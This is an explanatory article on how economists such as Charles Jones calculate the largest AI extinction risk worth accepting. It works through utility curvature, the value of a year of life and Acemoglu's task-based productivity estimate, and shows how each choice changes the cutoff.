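# How three models of AI's economic benefit change the extinction risk worth accepting

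## The question and the parts of the calculation

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might make people far richer, and it might also kill everyone. A small branch of economics studies how large a chance of human extinction would be worth taking for that prosperity. The answer is called the cutoff risk, written δ* ("delta star"), and it is the largest one-time probability of extinction at which adopting AI gives at least as much expected welfare as not adopting it.

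The cutoff depends heavily on how much people value extra income. Charles I. Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) puts it at 35% under one common assumption about that value and at 1.9% under another, with AI bringing the same growth in both cases. The cutoff also depends on whether AI raises living standards once, speeds up their growth permanently, or sends them to infinity at some finite date.

### Jones's question

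Jones, who teaches at Stanford, has long studied the causes of long-run growth. His 2023 working paper became a journal article, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in *American Economic Review: Insights*. In a later talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he called its subject the Oppenheimer question. In the film about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicists calculate the chance that the first atomic test will ignite the atmosphere and report that it is very small. Jones wanted to know how small is small enough. In his version, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% a year in the United States over the past century and a half, but it also brings a one-time chance of killing everyone on Earth.

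A social planner, an imaginary figure who chooses for everyone and adds up everyone's welfare, makes a single yes-or-no choice about AI. If the planner says yes, everyone dies at once with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ, everyone survives and consumption follows a better path from then on. If the planner says no, life continues on the old path, with no danger from AI.

Using a planner simplifies the calculation but hides people's disagreement about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that poor people gain more from an extra thousand dollars than rich people do, so they should be more willing to gamble. He also suspects that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

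Jones's paper also contains a simpler model, which is easy to confuse with the yes-or-no choice because both produce a figure of about one in three. In the simpler model, the planner chooses how many years to run an AI that adds 10% to consumption and a 1% chance of extinction with each year of use. Under log utility, a standard way of describing how extra income becomes less valuable as income rises, the best choice is 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the accumulated chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. That figure depends on the assumed yearly danger, and if the danger is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never switches the AI on. The cutoff from the yes-or-no choice requires no assumption about how dangerous AI is. It is the highest risk worth accepting, which readers can compare with their own estimate of the danger.

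### Consumption, growth, utility and welfare

Consumption is what people use up in a year, such as food, housing, travel, medical care and entertainment. Jones takes American consumption per person to be around $40,000 a year. The calculation uses only ratios, so it is easier to set today's level to 1. A consumption of 3 then means a society three times as rich as today's.

If consumption grows at a steady rate g, after t years it is e^(gt) times its starting level, where e is about 2.718. This formula compounds growth continuously, but compounding once a year gives nearly the same numbers. Consumption doubles about every 35 years at 2% annual growth and about every seven years at 10%.

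Utility, written u(c), measures how good a year of life is at consumption c, with death at zero. More consumption always raises utility, but each further dollar adds less than the one before. Economists call the speed of that decline curvature, written γ. Jones's acceptable extinction risk falls from 35% to 1.9% solely because γ rises from about 1 to 3.

Welfare adds up utility over all future years, and it gives later years less weight. The effective discount rate, r, sets how much less: a year of life t years from now has the weight e^(−rt). At a rate of 2%, a year of life 35 years ahead counts half as much as this year, and one 70 years ahead counts a quarter. In symbols, welfare is

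W = ∫ e^(−rt) u(c(t)) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity.

If utility never changed, this would come to u/r, so at 2% an endless future is worth fifty times this year's utility.

Jones builds r from three parts: r = ρ − b + m, where ρ is plain impatience (the preference for having good things sooner), b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Births and deaths matter because the planner counts the welfare of everyone alive in each year. A higher birth rate means more people in future years, which gives those years more weight, and a higher death rate has the opposite effect. Population size itself multiplies welfare with AI and welfare without it equally, so it cancels.

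Extinction risk can also enter the discount rate. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) assumes that humanity faces the same small risk of extinction every year, and derives a discount rate equal to the death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. In Jones's model the risk comes only once, at adoption, so it stays outside the discount rate r and appears as a single factor of 1 − δ. Anyone comparing published numbers needs to know which kind of risk each paper uses.

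Expected welfare is the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A coin toss between a welfare of 100 and a welfare of 0 has an expected welfare of 50. Using this rule involves an ethical judgment. Jones admits that his planner regards the certain death of a tenth of the population and a 10% chance of extinction as equally bad, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think extinction is worse, and a planner who agreed with them would accept less risk than the formula allows.

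### The formula for the cutoff

Write W₀ for welfare without AI and W_A for welfare with AI if everyone survives. Death has a utility of zero, so the branch in which everyone dies adds nothing, and the expected welfare of a yes is (1 − δ) × W_A. The planner should adopt if

(1 − δ) × W_A ≥ W₀.

Dividing both sides by W_A and rearranging gives δ ≤ 1 − W₀/W_A. The largest risk that satisfies this is the cutoff:

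δ* = 1 − W₀/W_A.

Suppose welfare is 100 without AI and 125 with it. The cutoff is 1 − 100/125, or 20%, because an 80% chance of 125 is worth 100. The cutoff would be one third if AI raised welfare by half, and one half if AI doubled it.

It is often more useful to run the formula backwards, starting with a risk and finding the welfare gain that would justify it. To justify a risk δ, AI has to multiply welfare by at least 1/(1 − δ). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". At 10%, AI would have to raise welfare, summed over the whole future, by about 11%. Even a technology that multiplied incomes many times over might not do this, because a tenfold rise in consumption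 may produce a large rise in welfare or a very small one. Hinton's 10% is well below Jones's 35% cutoff and about five times Jones's 1.9% cutoff.

Doubling every utility number leaves the cutoff unchanged, because W₀ and W_A double together. Adding a constant to both does change it. Adding 100 to each figure in the example lowers the cutoff from 20% to 11%, because the planner would lose more in an extinction while the gain from AI stays the same. The cutoff therefore depends heavily on how much better life today is than death, which is assigned a utility of zero. The evidence for that difference is what people will pay to avoid dying.

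### Three forms the benefit could take

Calculating W₀ requires a forecast of life without AI, and economists mostly agree that growth would continue at its past rate. The models differ in their forecasts of life with AI, which are needed to calculate W_A.

A level jump raises consumption once by a factor λ, after which growth returns to its old rate. People then remain λ times as rich as they would have been. Jones's simpler model is a level jump, since all the gains arrive at once and consumption then stays constant.

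With growth acceleration, AI permanently raises the growth rate from g₀ to g_A, so the gap between the worlds with and without AI widens every year. The Industrial Revolution is a loose precedent. Trammell and Korinek (2020) note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that it raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year.

In a singularity, growth speeds up so fast that consumption reaches infinity at a finite date. Jones simplifies this by assuming it happens on the day AI is adopted. Trammell and Korinek, who survey growth models that allow singularities, note that basic physics rules out both a singularity and endless exponential growth. They read both kinds of growth as descriptions of how an economy might behave for some time, until land or energy runs short.

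The table gives consumption per person, with today's level set to 1. The figures are calculated from the rule in the first column. The doubling and the year 40 date are arbitrary, chosen to make the shapes visible.

| Path | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: 2% growth | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Level jump: consumption doubles at once, then 2% growth | 2.4 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
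| Growth acceleration: 10% growth from the start | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
| Singularity in year 40: growth starts at 2% and keeps rising | 1.3 | 3.0 | infinite |

The last row follows c(t) = (1 − t/40)^(−0.8). Its growth rate is 2% at the start, 8% in year 30 and 20% in year 36.

After ten years the level jump is at 2.4 and the growth acceleration at 2.7, so a decade of good economic data might not distinguish them. The singularity is the poorest of the three AI paths at both year 10 and year 30, and it overtakes steady 10% growth only in the last few months before year 40. Because the cutoff depends on the whole path, a forecaster who knew the next thirty years perfectly could still be badly wrong about the benefit. How much the later years matter depends on the discount rate and on whether utility has an upper limit.

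### The standard values

One set of numbers, taken from Jones's calibration, makes the three models comparable.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person today | c₀ | 1 |
| Growth without AI | g₀ | 2% a year |
| Fast growth with AI | g_A | 10% a year |
| Effective discount rate | r | 2% a year |
| Value of a year of life, in years of current consumption | v | 6 |

These values are illustrative, and some are better supported than others. The 2% growth rate is based on a long record. The 10% rate has no such record, and Jones chose a figure that high to give AI the benefit of the doubt. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes higher, suggesting that output growth could climb towards 20–30% a year once machines can do all human work. The discount rate is the sum of two parts. Impatience minus the birth rate is 1%, and the death rate is also 1%, which corresponds to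 a life expectancy of 100 years. Houlden's summary for non-economists, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, puts the discount rates used in the United States and Britain at roughly 2–4%, and notes that people who care most about the far future generally prefer less than 1%. The value of a year of life is an American average.

Jones calls the exercise a toy model and says its results are not predictions or recommendations. The difference between two cutoffs calculated from the same values is more reliable than either cutoff alone.

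### The order of the steps

1. Choose a utility function. This means picking the curvature γ and then fixing the distance between today's life and death so that a year of life is worth v.
2. Choose the path of consumption with AI: level jump, growth acceleration or singularity.
3. Discount. Apply r to both paths, add up W₀ and W_A, and calculate δ* = 1 − W₀/W_A.
4. Add benefits other than consumption. An AI that speeds up medicine could lengthen lives, and longer lives change the discount rate as well as the size of the population.
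5. Allow for uncertainty. Nobody knows the right curvature or the right path, so the planner needs a way to combine several candidates into one decision.
6. Check the result. Recalculate it from the formula and try cases with a known answer. An AI that brings no gain, for example, must have a cutoff of zero.

The utility function comes first because it determines how much welfare differs between the table's values of 5.4 and 148.

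The set-up leaves out spending on safety, delay, and outcomes that are worse than death or that stop short of extinction. Jones acknowledges the first two. He writes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, and that a calculation like his applies only then. He took up safety spending separately in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that does safety research before resuming development, and defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its main scenario, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from a forecasting group's judgement, so the scenario illustrates how much a delay could reduce the risk but is weak evidence about the actual danger.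 A planner with that option would have little reason to accept a risk merely because it fell below δ*.

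## Setting the utility function

Jones uses a formula that is standard in macroeconomics and finance. Economists call it constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. It is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1,

u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1,

where log means the natural logarithm. The planner has to choose the curvature γ and the constant ū ("u-bar"), which sets how far life stands above death.

The slope of the function, c^(−γ), is the value of a little more consumption. Doubling consumption cuts the slope to half its old value at γ = 1, a quarter at γ = 2 and an eighth at γ = 3. These proportions are the same for rich and poor people, which is why the name includes "constant".

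The table shows how much utility each doubling of consumption adds. Today's consumption is set to 1, so the utility function's slope at that point is 1 for every γ. One unit of utility is therefore worth about one year of today's consumption in every row, which makes the rows comparable.

| Curvature γ | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 512 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 5.0 |
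| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.0000014 |

The choice of γ makes little difference for someone whose income is about to double once, because the gain at γ = 0.7 is only about twice the gain at γ = 3. But the gain from the tenth doubling is more than three million times as large at 0.7 as at 3. An economy growing at 10% a year doubles ten times in about 70 years, so a disagreement about γ is mostly a disagreement about the value of very great wealth, including whether there is a limit to the utility it can provide.

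### Why death is zero and what the constant does

A utility scale has no natural zero, so Jones was free to set the utility of death at zero. A life worth living must then have a utility above zero, but the term c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) alone does not ensure this. At γ = 2 the term equals −1/c. It is −1 at today's consumption and −0.5 at twice today's, and it approaches zero as consumption grows without limit. Every life would therefore be worse than death, however high its consumption.

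Without the constant ū in the utility function, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk can be negative. At γ = 2, with the standard discount rate of 2%, welfare is −1/(0.02 + 0.02) = −25 without AI and −1/(0.02 + 0.10) = −8.3 with 10% growth. The cutoff is then 1 − 25/8.3, or −200%, which is impossible for a probability. A planner using these figures would prefer extinction, because expected welfare rises with the chance that everyone dies. Setting ū = 7 adds 7/0.02 = 350 to both welfare figures, making them 325 and 341.7. The cutoff becomes 4.9%, the figure Jones publishes for γ = 2.

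With log utility the same mistake is much harder to spot, because it gives a cutoff between 0 and 100% that a reader might believe. Leaving ū at zero gives today's life a utility of zero, so welfare is 50 without AI and 250 with 10% growth, and the cutoff is 80%. With the constant included, the cutoff is 36%.

In most of economics this constant doesn't matter. A shopper choosing between apples and pears, or a saver choosing between this year and next, behaves the same way whatever number is added to utility in every year. Sherwin Rosen, an economist at the University of Chicago, pointed out in 1988 that the constant does matter when the length of life is at stake. An extra year of life adds a full year's utility, so a higher constant makes longevity more valuable relative to goods. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel applied this kind of reasoning to medical research in 2003 and 2006. In an earlier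 working paper, Jones credits them with showing that future reductions in mortality would have enormous economic value.

Many early papers left the constant out and kept γ between 0 and 1, where the bare term is positive. Without ū, γ alone sets the value of a year of life, though the two ought to be separate. A year of life is worth 1/(1 − γ) years of consumption, which is 3.3 years when γ = 0.7 and 2 when γ = 0.5. Hall and Jones restored the constant in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), which allowed them to use a γ well above 1. They wanted to explain why health care rose from 5.2% of American spending in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000. In their model, people buy more medicine as they grow richer because a third car adds little to a rich person's year, while an additional year of life adds as much as ever. The rise in health spending fits a γ above 1 but is weak evidence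 for one, because costly new medical technology and generous insurance could also push spending up. The AI calculation uses the same utility function but replaces the choice between cars and medicine with a choice between growth and survival.

### The value of a year of life

The value of a year of life, v, links ū to what people will pay to avoid dying. Deriving it takes three steps.

1. A year of life brings u(c) units of utility.
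2. Dividing by the slope, u′(c), converts those units into consumption, because the slope is the utility of one more unit of consumption.
3. Dividing by c expresses the answer in years of consumption.

The result is v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c) × c). Under CRRA the bottom of the fraction is c^(−γ) × c = c^(1−γ), and so

v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ − 1),

or v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1. At today's consumption, c = 1, this is v = ū − 1/(γ − 1). Turned round, it gives the calibration:

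ū = v + 1/(γ − 1).

With v = 6, the constant is 6 at γ = 1, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3. When γ is above 1, the constant equals 6 + 1/(γ − 1), where 6 is the utility of today's life and 1/(γ − 1) is the upper limit on what additional consumption could add to that utility.

Jones derives v from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay, or what extra wages they demand, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Jones uses that figure for a 40-year-old with perhaps 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Dividing that by annual consumption of $40,000 gives a v of 6.25, which he rounds to 6.

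Dividing by 40 treats a year of life at age 79 as worth the same as next year. If people discount later years at 2% a year, 40 years count as only about 27.5. A year of life is then worth about $363,000, or nine times annual consumption. Extinction becomes a larger loss, so with v = 9 the cutoff at γ = 2 falls from 4.9% to 3.4%. The $10 million is also based on payments involving tiny risks, and the calculation relies on the utility function to extend them to extinction risks that may be as high as one in three.

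The next table shows what the calibration implies at consumption levels other than today's American average. The dollar amounts assume that c = 1 means $40,000 a year.

| γ | Constant ū | v if consumption doubles | Consumption at which life is no better than death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.5 | none |
| 1 | 6 | 6.7 | about $100 |
| 2 | 7 | 13 | about $5,700 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 25.5 | about $11,100 |

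The third column shows why curvature makes the planner cautious. At γ = 3, people twice as rich as today's Americans would value a year of life at more than 25 years of consumption and would be very reluctant to risk their lives for more money.

The last column is implausible, since many people in poor countries live on less than $5,700 a year and plainly do not regard their lives as worthless. The formula also has a problem above that line. Rosen noticed that when v falls below 1, a person would do better by accepting a higher risk of death in return for proportionally higher consumption, as if danger were a benefit. Jones puts it more simply. Anyone would give up a year's consumption to have that year's consumption, so v should be at least 1. At γ = 3, v falls below 1 at about $19,200. The cutoff calculation avoids the problem because consumption only rises from today's American level,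 but a planner who wanted to count the world's poor separately could not just apply the same utility function at lower incomes.

### What studies find for γ

A higher γ means a person will accept less risk. In a gamble with equal chances of doubling their consumption for life and losing some share of it for life, a person with γ = 1 would accept a possible loss of up to half. The limit is a third at γ = 2, 24% at γ = 3, and 7% at γ = 10.

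Chetty (2006), in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, inferred γ from how people's working hours respond to wages. Suppose someone who lives on wages alone gets a 1% raise. Each hour of work now buys 1% more, which is a reason to work longer. But the worker is also about 1% richer, so each extra purchase is worth γ% less. The reward for one more hour therefore changes by (1 − γ)%. At γ = 3 it would fall by 2%, and people would cut their hours sharply whenever pay went up. A large body of research on wages and working hours does not find this.

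Chetty turned this reasoning into a formula and applied it to 33 sets of published estimates. The resulting values of γ averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.15 to 1.78. He then allowed for the possibility that spending makes work easier to bear, in which case people with a high γ might keep working after a raise. To bound that effect, he looked at people who had lost their jobs, whose consumption typically fell by less than 10%, and at people who had retired or become disabled. With a generous allowance for the effect, the average rose to 0.97. His central estimate is 1. His upper bound is 2, because a higher γ would require people to cut their hours after a raise by more than any of the 33 sets showed. The journal version, *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), also gives an average of about 1.

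*The Economics of p(doom)*, a later paper on AI risk by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites Chetty's result and a second paper from 2006 for a higher γ of 1.5, which they call "empirically reasonable." They also prefer a γ above 1 because, they write, most of the estimates they cite are in that range. But most of Chetty's estimates are not above 1, and before the allowance for spending that makes work easier, only three of his 33 were above 1.25. A γ of 1.5 is within his range but is not his central estimate. He derives it for an economy in which hours do not respond to wages and income from capital is half as large as income from work.

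In Growiec and Prettner's model, with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth, the planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction at γ = 1 but only a 0.28% risk at γ = 1.5. The gap is this wide partly because the model sets utility to zero at bare subsistence.

Saving and investment also provide evidence about γ. Someone who plans well spends until another dollar spent today brings as much utility as saving it and spending it later with its return. Researchers observe returns and spending growth, then find the γ that satisfies this condition, called the consumption Euler equation. With ordinary CRRA utility, a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate raises consumption growth by 1/γ of a percentage point. That fraction is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how willing people are to shift spending between years.

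Economists can also use the same equation to infer people's attitudes to risk from their limited holdings of shares, which have returned more than safe assets over long periods. Explaining these holdings with curvature alone takes a very large γ. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott argued in 1985 that 10 was a reasonable maximum, and many later modellers adopted 10.

Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time. The median was 1.26 in economics and 17.8 in finance, with much higher averages. They then corrected for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals favour large and statistically convincing results. Imprecise studies need a large estimate to look convincing, so when the least precise studies report the highest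 values, publication bias may be the cause. The correction cut the averages about sevenfold, to 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, depending on the method. Their revised version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (2025), uses the same estimates and again finds that reported values are systematically too high.

The split between economics and finance is rough, since Elminejad and colleagues assigned each study mainly by the journal that published it, but the difference remained when they controlled for data and methods. Chetty's work suggests one reason for the gap. If evidence on working hours rules out a γ above 2, something other than curvature must be making investors so cautious, such as a special dislike of losses or a reluctance to give up habits. The AI calculation needs only the curvature, because it depends on how much people benefit from extra consumption. On that reading, the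 finance estimates are too high for this calculation.

Studies of saving point to a higher γ than studies of work. Elminejad and colleagues cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Havranek, which put the elasticity of intertemporal substitution at about one third after correcting for similar biases. Under CRRA, this means γ is about 3. They therefore warn readers not to take their own estimate of 1 as support for log utility, which would also require the elasticity to be 1.

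What people at different incomes pay for safety ought to be the most direct evidence on γ. The formula for v implies that when consumption rises by 1%, the dollar value of a year of life rises by γ + 1/v per cent. With v = 6, a person who is 10% richer should value a year of life about 12% more at γ = 1, 23% more at γ = 2 and 35% more at γ = 3. Chetty reports that Louis Kaplow used this link in 2005 to put an upper limit on γ, since the rich would pay far more for safety if the value of extra consumption fell quickly. If studies showed that people with twice the income pay twice as much for safety, γ would have to be around 0.8 at v = 6. This is a problem for anyone who takes v from payments for safety and γ from studies of saving, because the same formula has to fit both.

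The three values that Jones uses rest on different evidence. Labour supply and the corrected risk estimates in economics favour 1 (log utility), savings behaviour favours 3, and 2 is the highest value consistent with Chetty's data. This evidence does not justify either dismissing log utility as unrealistic or treating it as established.

### One parameter, three jobs

In the AI calculation, γ describes people's attitude to risk, as in the gamble over lifetime consumption. It also determines how readily they move spending between years, which 1/γ measures, and how much a richer future is worth compared with the lives that extinction would end. One number fills all three roles because, under CRRA and expected utility, the planner adds up the same u(c) across years and across possible outcomes.

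No single number fits people's behaviour towards both risk and delay, because the corrected estimates in economics are about 1 for risk and 3 for delay. Economists have disagreed about what the Euler equation measures when a study does not separate the two. Robert Hall argued in 1988 that it mostly measures attitudes to time, while Narayana Kocherlakota argued in 1990 that it is more informative about attitudes to risk.

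There are no data on how people choose when extinction is at stake. Growiec and Prettner call the assumption "an important caveat" to their results. They see no obvious reason why a person's wish to spread spending evenly over a lifetime should match humanity's prudence about its own survival, and they do not know how to combine the attitudes of people who differ. Evolution gives one reason to expect more caution about extinction than about individual death, because a family or population can make up for one person's death by having children but cannot recover from the death of everyone. On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and like Jones they suspect that such people tolerate more risk than most.

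They suggest that future work adopt Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, which give attitudes to risk and to delay separate parameters. In a simplified version, the planner keeps Jones's u(c) but is also averse to gambling with the whole future, and so ranks the options by the expected square root of welfare. The rule becomes (1 − δ) × √W_A ≥ √W₀, and the cutoff is 1 − √(W₀/W_A). Jones's 35% then falls to 19%, and his 1.9% falls to about 1%. A planner who used the logarithm of welfare instead would accept no risk, however rich the survivors became, because extinction means zero welfare and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

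## Modelling the benefit as a one-time rise in consumption

The most modest of the three consumption paths with AI is the level jump, a one-time rise by a factor λ. Some of the best-known forecasts of AI's economic effect describe such a jump, although people often quote them as annual growth rates.

### Why a better technology can raise income only once

Robert Solow's 1956 growth model is the standard account of a level effect. Output depends on labour, technology and capital, which means machines, buildings and software. People save a fixed share of output and invest it in more capital. Each extra machine adds less to output than the one before, while wear and tear grows with the number of machines, so eventually savings are only just enough to cover the wear and tear. From then on, income per person grows only as fast as technology improves.

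Suppose a new technology makes every worker and machine 10% more productive, once. Output rises by 10% straight away. People save a share of this larger output, so capital builds up until wear and tear again offsets new investment. If owners of capital receive 43% of income, as they do in American business, output per person ends up permanently about 18% higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. For growth to be permanently faster, technology would have to keep improving faster.

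Automation has the same effect if it reaches only some tasks. If AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs and does them for free, total costs fall by 5% once, not every year.

### Acemoglu's task calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, built the best-known low estimate on this reasoning in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He treats the economy as a collection of tasks that either people or machines perform. He then uses Hulten's theorem (1978) to estimate the rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. According to the theorem, this rise equals the affected tasks' share of gross domestic product (GDP) multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. The theorem is accurate for small changes, when the side effects of workers moving between tasks are small enough to ignore.

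1. **Exposed tasks.** Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 rate 19,265 work tasks for how much of each one AI could do. Acemoglu keeps those where the answer is more than half and weights them by wages, which gives 20% of the economy.
2. **Profitable tasks.** A study of computer vision, AI that interprets images, found that firms could profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Acemoglu applies that share to all AI, and 0.20 × 0.23 is 4.6%.
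3. **Cost saving.** In one experiment, ChatGPT helped professionals finish writing tasks 40% faster. In another, an AI assistant helped customer service staff resolve problems 14% faster. The average is a 27% saving on labour, and labour is 53.5% of costs in these industries, so the total saving is 14.4%.
4. **Total.** 0.046 × 0.144 is 0.0066, a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06 percentage points a year.

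Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments used tasks with a clear measure of success. He classes about a quarter of the exposed work, such as diagnosing or advising, as hard for AI to learn. He guesses that labour savings there would be only 7%, which lowers the total to 0.53%.

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest more. If capital grows in line with output, the ten-year gain in GDP is between 0.93% and 1.16%. If firms invest as heavily as they did in earlier waves of automation, it is between 1.4% and 1.56%. The midpoint of the full range is about 1.25%.

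Acemoglu's final version appeared in print in *Economic Policy* in 2025, and he has hardly changed his mind since. In June 2026 he still expected firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026). He estimated gains of 0.55% in productivity and 1–1.5% in GDP. He said huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task.

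### Replies to Acemoglu

The weakest input is the 23%. Acemoglu concedes that extending it from images to all AI is "not an innocuous step", and he says that raising the share of affected tasks is the only change that would make a sizeable difference to his result. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts his result with an estimate from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of what people do with Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year, or between 7% and 20% over ten years. For Acemoglu's formula to give even 7%, AI would have to cut total costs by 35% in all the exposed tasks, including the three-quarters where he expects firms not to use it. Anthropic's estimate may be too high, because the company has a commercial interest in a high number and people who choose to use Claude probably use it where it helps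 most.

The cost saving is less contentious. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review by Alex Imas that runs to March 2026, collects dozens of studies with widely varying results. Across three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers, those using an AI tool completed 26% more pieces of work. In a smaller trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. A saving of 27% looks reasonable beside these results. But Acemoglu's baseline includes only gains in speed, and AI can also improve quality. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI-supported breast screening cut scan readings by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

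Another objection is that the formula omits some of the ways AI could raise productivity. Acemoglu lists four and counts two, automation and help for workers in their existing tasks. He leaves out better performance in tasks that machines already do, and discusses new tasks without adding them to his totals. He also sets aside faster scientific progress, which he thinks is unlikely to have large effects within ten years. If AI did keep speeding up research, the benefit would no longer be a one-time rise in consumption.

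Acemoglu's framework also shows how large a level jump could become. He assumes that tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, so the tasks that AI cannot do limit total output. If AI did a share s of all work at no cost, the same workers and machines would then produce 1/(1 − s)² times as much. Automating his 4.6% at no cost would raise output by about 10%. Doubling output would require automating 29% of the economy at no cost.

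### From the jump to the cutoff

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A jump multiplies consumption by λ in every future year, which divides the 1/c term by λ. Welfare without AI is again 325, made up of 350 from the constant minus 25 from the 1/c term. With AI it is 350 − 25/λ. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − 325/(350 − 25/λ) = (λ − 1)/(14λ − 1).

Under log utility, the jump adds log λ to utility in every year, and at a 2% discount rate an endless stream of that gain is worth 50 × log λ. Welfare without AI is 350, so

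δ* = log λ/(7 + log λ).

The same method at γ = 3 gives welfare of 316.7 without AI and 325 − 8.33/λ² with AI. The table shows the resulting cutoffs.

| Rise in consumption | Log utility | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (middle of Acemoglu's GDP range) | 0.18% | 0.095% | 0.065% |
| 10% (his 4.6% of tasks done for nothing) | 1.3% | 0.69% | 0.45% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9.0% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
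| 900% (a tenfold rise) | 25% | 6.5% | 2.5% |

For small gains, dividing the percentage gain by 7, 13 or 19 gives roughly the cutoff for γ = 1, 2 or 3. If consumption never grew, the divisor would be 6 in every case, because a year of life is valued at 6 years of consumption. Growth raises the divisor because future people will be richer even without AI. Their lives will therefore be worth more in terms of consumption and, at γ = 2 or 3, the extra consumption will add less to their welfare.

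At γ = 2, a planner should therefore refuse Acemoglu's gain if it carries a risk above about one in a thousand. For a 20% gain, Anthropic's highest figure, the cutoff is still only about 1.3%. Under log utility, consumption would have to rise at once by a factor of 2.2 to justify a 10% risk, the estimate that Hinton called not unreasonable. At γ = 2, no rise is large enough to justify that risk, because the cutoff approaches only 25/350, or 7.1%, as λ grows.

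The risk and the benefit being compared have to come from the same technology. Jones expects the danger to be greatest in the cases where AI also makes people much richer, and an AI that can profitably do only 5% of tasks seems unlikely to kill everyone. Setting Acemoglu's benefit against a risk estimate for superhuman AI would therefore combine two different forecasts, and a cutoff of one in a thousand does not mean that today's AI is too dangerous to use.

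### A slow phase-in

The formula assumes that the whole gain arrives on the first day. If consumption instead rises gradually over 20 years to twice what it would have been without AI, the economy grows by about 5.5% a year for those 20 years and by 2% afterwards. The cutoff then falls from 9.0% to 7.5% under log utility, from 3.7% to 2.7% at γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 1.3% at γ = 3.

The delay matters more at high γ because growth without AI would make people about 50% richer after 20 years, and a slow phase-in mostly misses the early years, when extra consumption is most valuable. If the full doubling came only in year 20, the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 1.7%. Spreading Acemoglu's 1.25% gain evenly over his ten years lowers its cutoff only slightly, from 0.095% to 0.08%.

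### Common errors in using these estimates

Acemoglu's model is static. It compares an economy before AI with one after, and the annual figure of 0.06 points comes from dividing the result by ten. A reader who sees "a 1.25% gain in GDP", or 0.125 points a year, might mistakenly add it to the growth rate forever. Growth would then be 2.125% a year, and the cutoff would rise from 0.095% to 0.23% at γ = 2 and from 0.18% to 0.88% under log utility. If the reader added the full 1.25 points every year, the cutoffs would be 1.8% and 8.2%, about 19 and 46 times too high.

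*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a chart that could lead readers to mistake a one-time gain for lasting growth. The chart plots five scenarios for world GDP per person up to 2050, each using the average annual growth rate that a published study implies. Two of those studies estimate a gain of a few per cent over a decade. The chart keeps adding gains at the same rate for 25 years, but a one-time rise in the level of GDP would stop adding to growth after the first ten.

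It is also a mistake to treat GDP as consumption, because GDP includes investment and welfare in this calculation depends only on what people consume. Acemoglu's GDP gains of 1.16% and 1.56% start from the same 0.66% rise in productivity. The higher figure assumes that firms use more capital for each unit of output, and he points out that the extra GDP adds nothing to welfare, because people consume less to fund the extra investment. The electricity that AI systems use also raises measured GDP without being a benefit in itself.

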